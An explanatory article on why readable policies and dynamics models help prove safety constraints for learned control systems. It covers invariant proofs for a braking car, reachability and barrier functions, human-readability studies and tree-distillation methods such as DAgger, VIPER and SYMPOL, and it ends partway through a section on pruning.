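# Why interpretable policies and world models matter for verifying safety constraints in learned control systems

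## What does it mean to verify that a learned controller is safe?

A control system steers a physical process by repeatedly measuring it and acting on it. A thermostat measures temperature and operates a switch, while a self-driving car measures positions and speeds and operates a throttle and brakes. In a learned control system, the rule for acting comes from training on data instead of from an engineer's equations. Researchers have trained such rules for cars, robot arms and power grids. Verifying such a system means proving that it satisfies a safety constraint, such as a car never hitting what is in front of it, on every run that the stated conditions allow. Some researchers argue that these proofs become easier if people can read the trained rule and any trained model of its surroundings.

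### The policy, the model and the loop

The state s of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. For a car approaching an obstacle, the gap and the speed may be enough. An action is something the controller can do, such as brake. The policy π (or controller) is the rule that maps a state to an action, and the dynamics model f (or world model) is a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Running the two together gives the closed loop:

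s′ = f(s, π(s))

The policy chooses an action from the current state, the model predicts the next state s′ from that state and action, and s′ becomes the new current state. Safety is a property of this loop, not of the policy alone. For example, the rule "brake when the gap is under 30 metres" is safe for a car at 10 m/s that can stop within 10 metres, but not at 30 m/s, where the same brakes need 90 metres. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) also argues that an analysis that only relates a neural network's inputs to its outputs cannot establish safety, because it leaves out the physics that turns each action into the next input.

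A learned policy usually comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward at each step. *Model-based Policy Optimization using Symbolic World Model* (Gorodetskiy, Mironov and Panov, 2024) sets out the standard formulation, in which training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode. Because an expectation is an average, a policy that crashes once in a hundred thousand episodes can score almost as well as one that never crashes, whereas a safety constraint has to hold on every allowed run.

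To learn a dynamics model, engineers record many transitions, each with a state, an action and the state that followed, and adjust the model until its predictions match the record. In many studies only π is learned and f comes from textbook physics. When f is learned as well, a proof about the loop applies to an approximation of the real system, so it needs to allow for the model's error. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2020) addresses this harder case, using neural networks for both π and f.

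### What there is to prove

A safety property requires that the system never enter a bad state. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) formalizes this as a requirement that every run starting in the permitted set of initial states stay outside the unsafe set at every time t ≥ 0. A parked car can meet this condition, so designers often also want a guarantee that the state will enter a goal region, either eventually or within a stated time. Roboticists tend to ask for both. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes such "reach-avoid" specifications, in which the robot must get to region A and always stay out of region B.

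Stability is a separate property that concerns behaviour near a target. Runs that start close enough to the target must stay close, and asymptotic stability, the stronger version, also requires their distance from it to shrink to zero. A drone that circles two metres above its landing pad and never comes down has not hit the ground, and it may have come within two metres of the pad on time, but it does not settle.

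### Why a clean test record is not a proof

A tester runs the system from a chosen starting state and checks the result, but there are infinitely many starting states and disturbances, so tests can cover only a sample of them. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes searching for any run that breaks the specification (falsification), searching for the most likely such run, and estimating the probability of failure. A single failing run proves that the system can violate its specification, but a search that finds none shows little about whether the system is safe. *Part-X* (2021) describes this as a major limitation that keeps falsification out of certification procedures. Its algorithm is meant to reduce the problem by bounding the probability that failures exist.

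A clean test record can be weak evidence of safety. A controller that crashes in 0.3 per cent of runs has about a one in twenty chance of completing 1,000 independent runs without a crash, since 0.997 to the power 1,000 is roughly 0.05. Even that figure applies only to starting conditions drawn in the same way as the tested ones.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives an example of the second limitation. The team trained a small neural network to brake, coast or accelerate behind another car, in a simulator modified so that other cars often braked hard. The network had no crashes in 1,000 runs that started with a hard-braking car ahead. A verifier, which is software that tries to prove a property for every state in a region, then ran for 1.9 hours and found 11,059 regions of states in which the network's action broke the safety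 condition. When the team started the simulator from one representative point in each region, 8,713 of the runs with a braking car ahead ended in a crash. Braking would have prevented all but 40 of these crashes. In those 40, even an emergency stop led to a crash, which the team traced to the simulator's coarse time step.

*Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) presents sampling as an alternative to formal methods that scales to larger systems but often gives up completeness. Formal methods can also be inconclusive. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe a verifier that can return "verified", "falsified", or "unknown" if the time limit passes before it has proved or refuted the property.

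### A car and a wall

A small example can carry a complete proof. A car drives towards a wall. Let d be the gap in metres and v the speed in metres per second. The brakes slow the car by 5 m/s², and every half second the policy picks one of two actions:

- if d ≥ v²/10 + 0.5v, hold the current speed;
- otherwise, brake.

The term v²/10 is the stopping distance, v²/(2b), with b = 5. The term 0.5v is the distance the car covers before the next decision. At 20 m/s the stopping distance is 40 metres and the threshold is 50.

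The safety constraint is d ≥ 0. We cannot prove it directly, because a car 10 metres from the wall at 20 m/s satisfies d ≥ 0 now but will soon violate it whatever the policy does. The proof needs a stronger condition that the loop preserves, such as d ≥ v²/10, which means that the gap is at least the stopping distance. We assume that this condition holds when the car sets off, because no controller can stop a car in time if it starts too close. We then have to show that if the condition holds at one decision, it holds at every moment up to the next.

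Suppose the policy holds the speed. After t seconds, with t at most 0.5, the speed is still v and the gap is d − vt. The policy only takes this branch when d is at least v²/10 + 0.5v, and vt is at most 0.5v, so

d − vt ≥ v²/10 + 0.5v − 0.5v = v²/10.

Suppose instead that it brakes. After t seconds the speed is v − 5t and the gap is d − vt + 2.5t². The stopping distance from the new speed is

(v − 5t)²/10 = v²/10 − vt + 2.5t².

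The gap and the stopping distance have both shrunk by vt − 2.5t², so the gap is still at least as long as the stopping distance. If the car stops before the half second is up, it stays where it is, with v = 0 and d ≥ 0.

Both branches preserve the condition, so by induction it holds for as long as the car drives. Since v²/10 is never negative, d is never negative either, and the car can touch the wall only at zero speed. For example, starting from 50 metres at 20 m/s, the car holds its speed for 10 metres, then brakes through the remaining 40 and stops with a gap of exactly zero. Starting from 49.9 metres at the same speed, it brakes at once, coasts for one interval at 17.5 m/s when the threshold allows it, then brakes again and stops 1.15 metres short. The proof establishes that these runs are safe without anyone having to trace them, and it covers every other combination of gap and speed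 that satisfies the starting condition.

*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) proves a fuller version of this example in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. In the paper, an arbitrary driving algorithm, possibly a learned one, requests an acceleration, and a simple safety controller either passes the request on or brakes as hard as it can. When the requested acceleration is zero, the rule for one of the paper's designs reduces to the threshold above. The proof leaves the braking strength and the decision interval as symbols, so it applies to many cars, and it allows decisions at irregular times as long as the wait never exceeds the stated maximum.

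Selvaraj and colleagues also found an error that is easy to make once the policy has more actions. Suppose the car is moving at 1 m/s and the policy may choose to brake gently, at 4 m/s². The car then stops after a quarter of a second, having covered 0.125 metres. A formula that uses only the car's state at the end of the half second treats the car as having reversed to where it began, and gives a required distance of 0.1 metres. If the wall is 0.11 metres away, the check passes but the car hits the wall. The same formula would even pass a formal proof if the model checked the state only at decision times, so the proof must also cover the moments in between.

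The same kind of invariant works when the obstacle is another car instead of a wall. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses one to verify the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model, a set of rules for self-driving cars. If the rear car brakes only as hard as the rules require and the front car brakes as hard as it can, the rear car must still stop behind the point where the front car stops.

### Tools for less convenient systems

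Most systems cannot be proved safe with a short algebraic argument. One general approach is to compute the reachable set, which contains every state the closed-loop system can reach from a given set of starting states. If the reachable set does not overlap the unsafe set, the system is safe. The computation can also run backward from the unsafe set to find the states that can lead to it.

Li and colleagues note that exact reachable sets generally can't be computed when the dynamics are nonlinear and a neural network is in the loop. Tools instead compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the true one. If this larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set, and the proof is valid. If it does contain unsafe states, the result may be a false alarm. In the wall example, the proof above shows that starting gaps between 40 and 55 metres are all safe at speeds between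 18 and 20 m/s. Suppose a tool can describe sets only as ranges of gap and speed. The states in which the policy holds its speed include 41.4 metres at 18 m/s and 50 metres at 20 m/s. The smallest box around these states also contains 41.4 metres at 20 m/s, where the real policy would brake. The tool treats the car as coasting from there, which after half a second puts it at 31.4 metres and 20 m/s, too close to stop, so it raises a false alarm. Cutting the starting box into smaller pieces reduces the error but takes more computation.

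Stepping a reachable set forward also covers only as many steps as the tool computes. Teuber and colleagues observe that such guarantees tend to span seconds, whereas a cruise control should be safe however long the trip is. An invariant set, which is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside, removes the time limit. The states with d ≥ v²/10 form such a set.

A barrier function is a way to prove that a set is invariant without following any runs. It is a function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. (Some authors, including Dawson and colleagues, reverse the signs.) The proof shows that, everywhere in the set, h changes at a rate of at least −αh for some positive constant α. Near the boundary h is close to zero, so it can fall only slowly, and on the boundary it cannot fall at all. In the wall example, the margin d − v²/10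 plays a similar role for a controller that makes a decision every half second. The margin stays constant under braking and falls by at most 0.5v during one interval of coasting, and the threshold includes a reserve of 0.5v to cover that loss.

The corresponding tool for stability is a Lyapunov function, which behaves like energy in a system with friction. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every run, so the system must end up at the target. A run that starts below a given level of the function can never rise above it, so the states below each level form an invariant set. A Lyapunov function can therefore supply barrier functions, but a barrier function alone does not guarantee that the system reaches the target.

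### The argument for readable policies and models

The proof for the wall depended on being able to read the policy, the dynamics and the constraint. It split into two cases because the policy has two visible branches, and the braking case worked because the formulas for the dynamics showed the same terms in the gap and in the stopping distance. People write the constraint, so it is readable. Training produces the policy and the dynamics model, and if they are neural networks, we can't read off the branches or the matching terms that the proof used.

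Gorodetskiy and colleagues briefly explain why they prefer symbolic expressions to neural networks. Their system learns its dynamics model as a set of equations, one for each coordinate of the next state. They claim that symbolic forms are better suited to analysis, and that this has one benefit for policies and two for models.

An interpretable policy can be analysed to make sure that safety constraints hold. This idea predates the paper by Gorodetskiy and colleagues. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposed learning policies as short programs in a human-readable language, partly so that existing software for checking programs could reason about them. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) makes a similar claim for small decision trees with simple linear controllers at the leaves. Gorodetskiy and colleagues do not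 test the idea. Their experiments, on a pendulum, a two-jointed arm and a simulated car, measure how much data training needs and how well the equations predict, and include no safety proof.

They describe two benefits of a readable dynamics model. It can be reused in control methods other than the training procedure that produced it, and an engineer who reads its equations may learn something about the environment that helps in designing the control system. They add that because a symbolic model is usually a much simpler function than a trained network, it may capture the dynamics of a physical environment exactly. If it does, it should also predict well in states that the training data did not cover.

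## What makes a policy or model interpretable, and can people use it to judge safety?

Machine learning has no agreed definition of "interpretable". For safety proofs, the most useful notion is simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out by hand what a model will output. Zachary Lipton split it into two abilities in a 2018 essay, and *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) applies the split to policies. The first is the ability to compute the policy's action for a single state, and the second is the ability to read the whole policy and know what it does in every state.

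Following one decision in a decision tree can take much less work than understanding the whole tree. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, one decision takes ten comparisons, but a reader who wants to know everything the tree can do has to go through all 1,024 leaves. An investigator asking why a car braked at a particular moment only needs to follow one path. A safety constraint has to hold in every allowed state, so a reviewer checking it by reading needs the whole tree.

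### Four small examples

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, trained trees to imitate neural networks, including some that control LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down softly between two flags. One path through a tree runs as follows, in the simulator's units:

- Is the vertical velocity at most −0.05? Yes.
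- Is the angular velocity at most 0.02? Yes.
- Is the vertical velocity at most −0.1? Yes: fire the main engine.

The first question is redundant on this path. The lander fires its main engine if it is falling at 0.1 or faster and its angular velocity is at most 0.02.

A linear rule multiplies each state variable by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The same paper gives one for LunarLander:

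f = 1.81 − 0.0252x − 0.575y − 0.676vₓ − 2.69v_y + 1.12θ + 4.57ω − 0.536c_L − 1.12c_R

Here x and y are the position, vₓ and v_y the velocities, θ the angle and ω the angular velocity, while c_L and c_R are 1 when the left or right leg touches the ground. Rounding f to a whole number gives the action: 0 for nothing, 1 for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right engine. A reader can see that each extra 0.1 of downward speed adds 0.269 to f. But the rule controls the lander very badly. It treats the arbitrary numbering of the engines as a scale, and its errors build up until the lander crashes. Its total reward was −258 per cent of the original network's.

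A short program can combine several such rules. Kohler and colleagues print one for MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With p for position, v for velocity and the other variables renamed, it amounts to this:

```
left  =  0.969*p - 30.830*v + 0.575
coast = -0.205*p + 22.592*v - 0.630
right = -0.763*p +  8.237*v + 0.054
choose the action with the highest score
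```

Near the valley floor, at p = −0.5, a car moving right at 0.01 gets scores of −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the policy pushes it right. If the car is moving left at 0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and the policy pushes it left. The policy pushes the car the way it is already going, which makes each swing bigger.

Equations are the usual readable form for a dynamics model. For the car braking towards a wall, half a second of braking gives

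v′ = v − 2.5 and d′ = d − 0.5v + 0.625,

provided that the car does not stop before the half second is up. An engineer can check these numbers against known physics: 2.5 is a deceleration of 5 m/s² multiplied by half a second.

The inputs also need to be meaningful to the reader. For the Atari game MsPacman, Qian and colleagues trained trees on 16 features that a neural network extracts from the screen. The first test in one tree is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. A reader can follow the tree's tests to an action but can't tell from the tree what feature 13 represents, which the paper lists as a limitation. Because the tree has no variable for ghosts, the reader can't check it against a constraint about them.

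### Measuring readability without people

Studies with human readers are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measures a computer could calculate. They trained about 40,000 simple policies to imitate neural network policies for 16 tasks, ranging from balancing a pole to Atari games. The simpler policies were linear rules, decision trees, decision trees whose tests combine several variables, and small neural networks. The team then rewrote the policies as plain Python programs that perform every operation in sequence, much as a person would work through them. They used the time a program takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

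Without the rewriting, policies of the same type got nearly the same score regardless of size, although earlier user studies had found that a tree's size affects its readability.

The two measures can rank policies differently. Trees make decisions faster than neural networks, but a network can be shorter than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No type of policy offered the best trade-off between readability and reward on every task. A small network did best on LunarLander and a tree did best on Pong. None of the simpler policies, including the small networks, solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 state variables in this version. Across tasks, the number of state variables was the strongest predictor of how readable a good policy would be.

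These measures are valid only to the extent that a processor is a good stand-in for a person. Unlike a person, a processor doesn't lose its place in a long program, and it handles "feature 13" as easily as "vertical velocity". Kohler and colleagues defend the measures mainly by showing that they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, such as that trees are easier to understand than formulas.

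Other automatic measures sometimes disagree with each other. *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) fits a decision tree to the activity of each neuron in a small control network. It then tests whether three measures of how cleanly each neuron matches a single behaviour correlate with how compact the trees' explanations are. On simple control tasks, the correlations were 0.43 to 0.51 for one measure and between −0.15 and 0.16 for the other two.

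### Readable to a person, or tractable for a verifier

A policy can be readable by a person without being analysable by a verifier, and the reverse is also possible. Arguments for interpretable policies often treat these overlapping properties as one. A decision tree with 100,000 leaves is too large for a person to follow, but software can work through the leaves one by one. Any physics student can read the equation of a pendulum, but it contains the sine of the pendulum's angle, which can be a problem for a verifier. Given enough time, an algorithm can decide any statement about polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, but no algorithm can decide every such statement if sines are also allowed.

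Complexity theory describes more precisely what is easy for software. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about their decisions. One question is whether some of the inputs fix the output, whatever the other inputs are. Many safety questions have this form, such as whether a car always brakes when the gap is under 10 metres, regardless of its other inputs. For decision trees and single linear threshold rules, an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, so the work grows moderately with the size of the model. For neural networks with several layers, the question is coNP-complete, and every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

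The readable types have no clear ranking by computational difficulty either. Finding the smallest set of inputs that determines a decision takes polynomial time for a linear rule but is NP-complete for a decision tree. These are all worst-case results, so they do not rule out quick proofs for particular networks.

Kohler and colleagues tested part of this by generating 500 random queries per environment, each naming a range of states and a set of actions. The verifier had to determine whether any state in the range would make the policy choose one of those actions. For LunarLander, a useful query would be whether the policy ever pushes the lander downwards when it is already close to the ground. The team reported verification times only for queries where the answer was no, because that answer proves the policy never takes those actions in that range. These times rose steeply as the networks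 got larger and slower.

The experiment measured verification times only for small neural networks, because trees need different verification software and the times would not be comparable. It therefore supports the claim that small networks are easier to verify than larger ones, but provides no evidence that trees are easier to verify than networks. The queries also cover only single decisions and don't model the system's dynamics, so the answers don't show that the closed-loop system is safe.

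### Why explaining a network afterwards does not prove it safe

Many researchers leave the neural network in control and try to explain its decisions afterwards. One common method is an importance map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced a decision. The map does not give a rule for choosing actions, so it cannot be used to prove that the network is safe. Another method trains a readable policy to imitate the network. This produces a rule, but any proof about it applies to the imitation and not to the network in control.

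In the wall example, suppose a network brakes exactly when the safe rule does, except in a narrow band of states around 40 metres and 20 m/s, where it holds its speed. A tree trained on the network's decisions could easily miss the band and reproduce the safe rule, and a verifier would correctly prove the tree safe. But the network still controls the car. Half a second after reaching 40 metres at 20 m/s, the car is 30 metres from the wall at the same speed, needs 40 metres to stop, and crashes. To apply the proof to the network, someone would have to show that the network and the tree agree closely enough in every state that matters. That requires analysing the network, which the tree was meant to make unnecessary.

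In practice the agreement can be loose. For one LunarLander network, Qian and colleagues found that a tree chose the same action as the network in 78 per cent of states, and a logistic regression (a set of linear scores, one per action) did so in 73 per cent. Yet the tree earned 46 per cent of the network's reward, while the regression earned 198 per cent. Agreement that does not predict even average reward is a poor basis for a claim about every run.

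Replacing the network with the readable policy solves this problem, because the proof then applies to the controller that runs. But the policy that people review must be the one that runs. Qian and colleagues evaluated full trees but printed them cut to a depth of three to fit the page. A reviewer who approved a printed tree would have approved a different policy from the one that controlled the lander.

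### A flaw that reading exposed

The best example of a readable policy helping people find a fault comes from Pong, the video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that use only named quantities. Each agent gets a list of the objects on the screen and their positions and computes relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A decision tree then picks an action based on these. Across nine Atari games, the agents scored about as well as ordinary neural networks, or better.

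The team read the Pong tree and found that it chose moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so its paddle is almost always at nearly the same height as the ball (correlation above 99 per cent). To confirm the finding, the team made the opponent invisible but left it playing, and the agent's score fell to the level of random play. Ordinary neural networks failed in the same way, although their importance maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles and looked sensible. After the team removed the opponent from the inputs and retrained the agent, it could play with the opponent visible or invisible.

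Testing in the normal game probably would not have revealed this flaw, because the ball and the opponent's paddle almost never separate. Reading the tree gave the team a specific suspicion, and the modified game confirmed it. But the readers had built the agent themselves, and the flaw was large, since the policy relied on the wrong object. A smaller error, such as a threshold of 0.4 seconds where the braking rule needs 0.5, would be much harder to spot.

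### What happens when other people do the reading

Few studies have tested whether outside readers can use readable policies. Qian and colleagues gave 50 participants a decision tree for MsPacman and asked them to work out its action in four situations. They recorded the answers, response times and a trust rating from 1 to 5, and charted the results without giving an overall accuracy figure. The situations may not match the tree, since they list values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, whereas the paper's worked example from the same tree uses features 13, 7 and 11, with thresholds between about 1 and 20. Participants were not asked to find an unsafe branch, so even perfect scores would show only that people can follow one decision at a time.

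A much larger set of experiments did test whether people notice a model's mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others only its predictions, and the model used either two or eight features of the apartment. All participants saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so any differences came from how the team presented the model.

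In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind people who saw no formula. The model priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms much too high, because it added $350,000 per bathroom and did not adjust for the unusual combination. More surprisingly, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US median, gave the same result.

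The researchers suspect that the detail of the formula distracted people from the strange apartment, and the last two experiments suggest this too. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

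The participants were members of the public guessing prices, and engineers reviewing a controller may do better. But a controller is also likely to fail in unusual states, and a reviewer focused on its coefficients could miss those states too. The results suggest that reviewers should write down what the controller ought to do before reading it, and that software should flag unusual states.

### Checking the rules themselves

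Verification can prove that a system satisfies a constraint, but people still have to decide whether it is the right constraint, which engineers call validation. Suppose the sensor in the wall example measures the gap from the windscreen instead of the bumper. The car can then hit the wall even though the proof that d never falls below zero still holds. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements rather than to errors in carrying them out.

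Constraints for robots are often written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "always stay two squares away from red players" or "reach the flag within 30 steps". Its supporters often call it interpretable. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers that made this kind of claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on people other than their own authors.

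Their own experiment involved 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a simple game of capture the flag, each with a set of rules for the robots on one team. They had to decide whether the rules guaranteed a win, whether no plan could obey them, or whether some plans that obeyed them would lose. The average score was 45 per cent. Half the sets of rules guaranteed a win, so a participant who gave that answer every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

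Most errors involved accepting unsafe rules. People usually recognized good rules, but when the rules allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. Translating the formulas into English text or decision trees made no significant difference, although participants preferred the text. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

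Hurley and colleagues tried to improve on this with an exercise borrowed from teaching. Their study had 55 participants and used a simpler game with two possible answers, valid or invalid. Before answering, some participants had to draw paths that obeyed the rules, either three winning paths if they thought the rules were valid or one losing path if they did not. One group also got feedback on whether its paths obeyed the rules. The average score was 65 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. The groups that drew paths spent about twice as long on the task as the others but did not do significantly better.

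In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the paths broke the rules. Drawing correct paths did not prevent wrong judgements either. When the rules allowed a loss, people who wrongly approved them were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules. They had found a few ways to win and missed the way to lose, so their evidence, like a clean test record, covered only the cases they had tried.

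Participants in both experiments had to think about every path the rules allowed, which is harder than following a policy's decision in one state. This difficulty is relevant to safety because a safety constraint also covers every allowed run. The results give little reason to trust a person's approval of a formal constraint just because the person could read it.

Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could look for runs that only just obey the rules and show them to the reviewer, who would then only have to decide whether each run is acceptable. Some participants had already found a similar approach. One described imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, which is close to how a verifier searches for a counterexample.

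## How are readable controllers and models obtained, and what performance is lost?

A proof about a readable policy protects people only when that policy is in control, so any performance lost by using it instead of a neural network matters. Engineers can train a network and then train a simpler policy to imitate it, train the simple policy directly, or fit a short formula to recorded data. Fitting formulas also produces readable dynamics models. The performance loss ranges from none on small tasks to more than half the reward on a simulated walking robot.

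### Copying a neural network

Distillation trains a simple policy, the student, to imitate a neural network, the teacher. The simplest method is to run the teacher, record each state and the action chosen there, and fit a decision tree to these records. Because the records cover only states the teacher reaches, a mistake may take the tree to a state for which it has no examples, where it may make further mistakes.

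*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how quickly these errors can build up. Suppose the student picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the teacher visits, and a run lasts T steps. If one mistake never led to another, we would expect Tε mistakes per run. In the worst case, an early mistake spoils all the remaining steps, and the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, Tε is 0.1 and T²ε is 10.

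Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects examples from the states that the student reaches:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a first student to them.
2. Run the student and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up the action that the teacher would take in each of those states.
4. Add these examples to the record, fit a new student to the whole record, and go back to step 2.

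If a student strays into unfamiliar states, the next student trains on the teacher's corrections for those states. After a set number of rounds, the engineer keeps the student that did best on validation data. The expected performance loss grows only in proportion to T, the number of steps in a run, if the teacher can recover from a student's mistake within a few steps. But the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation when a single mistake can end the run, as when a balanced pole falls over.

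### Weighting mistakes by their cost

DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, changed this in an algorithm called VIPER. It uses two quantities that many reinforcement learning methods already estimate. Q(s,a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the teacher from then on. V(s) is the total if the teacher chooses the first action too. VIPER gives each recorded state the weight

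V(s) − min Q(s,a),

where the minimum is over all available actions. The weight is the cost of the worst possible action in that state. Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a new training set from the record and picks states in proportion to their weights.

In the wall example, suppose that the penalty is 100 points for a crash and 1 point for half a second of needless braking. When the car is 200 metres away at 20 m/s, the worst mistake is to brake, so the weight is 1. At 40 metres and the same speed, the worst mistake is to hold the speed. The car will then crash even if the teacher takes over half a second later, so the weight is about 100. Most of the fitted tree's branches will therefore serve to get the braking threshold right.

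Bastani and colleagues also constructed a small task in which ranking students by how often they disagree with the teacher gives the wrong order. One student differs from the teacher in a single state and earns no reward, while another differs almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward. Similarly, in Qian and colleagues' LunarLander experiments, the student that agreed less often with the network earned more reward.

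The weighting made trees much smaller on Atari Pong, where the policy received positions and speeds instead of pixels. To reach a perfect score of 21, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes and DAgger needed one with 7,967. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes, about a sixth as many as for 21, and DAgger needed 3,459.

A decision tree trained with VIPER still needs a separate safety proof. VIPER's state weights depend on the reward, so if the reward barely penalises a hazard, the states around it get little weight, and states that no training run reached get none. The mathematical guarantee behind VIPER also doesn't extend to decision trees, because it requires a kind of loss function that tree fitting lacks.

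### Why the student has to replace the teacher

The earlier example of a network with a narrow unsafe band showed that a tree can be safe when its teacher is not, but a tree can also have faults that its teacher lacks. Bastani and colleagues distilled a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong. It played perfectly in tests, but a verifier found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The network did not have this fault, but the team could not tell whether it had others.

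The researchers repaired the tree by adding one test at the top and proved that the repaired tree never loses. The proof applies only to the tree, so an operator who relies on it has to run the tree, even if the network scores higher.

### Training the tree itself

A student can also inherit its teacher's failures. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, compared trees of at most 16 leaves on 17 tasks. In one task, the agent must cross a three-dimensional grid where each cell has some chance of destroying it. VIPER's teacher never learned to cross, and both it and its student tree scored 0. A tree that Vos and Verwer trained directly scored 49.3, against 53.2 for the best network.

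Trees are difficult to train directly because they have hard thresholds. A network learns through small adjustments, guided by a gradient that measures how each one would change the result. If a tree tests whether the gap is at most 40 metres, moving the threshold to 40.1 changes the action in almost none of the recorded states, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. To get around this, engineers can train a "soft" tree, which follows both branches at once with different weights, and then convert it into an ordinary tree. The conversion can make the policy much worse. On Pendulum, a task of swinging an arm upright where 0 is a perfect score, a soft tree scored −310 and its converted version −1,343.

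Those figures come from *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024), which introduces SYMPOL, a method designed to avoid the conversion. To compare a variable x with a threshold τ, SYMPOL calculates 1/(1 + e^−(x−τ)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and rounds the result. With a threshold of 40 and a gap of 41, the value is 0.73, which rounds to 1, so the policy follows only one branch. SYMPOL ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient, which then shows that raising the threshold would lower the 0.73. SYMPOL uses a similar trick to select which variable each node tests.

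Changing the test at the top of a tree can change the policy's actions in every run, so training a tree is less stable than training a neural network. SYMPOL compensates by collecting larger batches of experience as training progresses. During training, a neural network still estimates how good each state is, but the finished policy doesn't use it. With redundant branches removed, the trees averaged about 50 nodes.

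The table compares average scores over 25 test runs, where higher is better. The distilled trees come from a simple version of DAgger and averaged 292 nodes.

| Task | SYMPOL tree | Distilled tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| MountainCar (continuous) | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −150 | 241 |

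Marton and colleagues say that SYMPOL has no "information loss", meaning the trained tree is the one that runs, but it can still perform worse than a network. On LunarLander, it scored far below the 200 that counts as solved. They suggest that trees suit environments built from categories, such as grids of walls and lava, better than those governed by physical relationships. On one lava grid, SYMPOL scored 0.95 and the network 0.76. They also found that VIPER did no better than the simpler distillation for small trees, so VIPER's advantage on Pong may apply mainly to larger trees.

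On another grid, the team could see from a SYMPOL tree that the agent had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, but had no rule for finding the goal, which had always been in the same corner. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it with the goal and lava in random positions, it solved the task.

Vos and Verwer train a tree policy without differentiating the tree. At each step, their method works out how the action probabilities in the recorded states should change, fits a new tree to the changed values, and keeps it if it is better. A tree with four leaves was enough to balance a pole that starts upright. A pole that starts hanging down needed 64 leaves according to one part of the paper and 128 according to another. They thought even a 29-node tree for this task might be too large to interpret completely.

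### Cutting a tree down

Pruning starts with a large tree and removes branches. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Their algorithm counts how often the policy visits each node, removes a batch of the least visited ones, and runs the smaller tree. If the reward has dropped too far, it restores the batch and tries removing each half separately.

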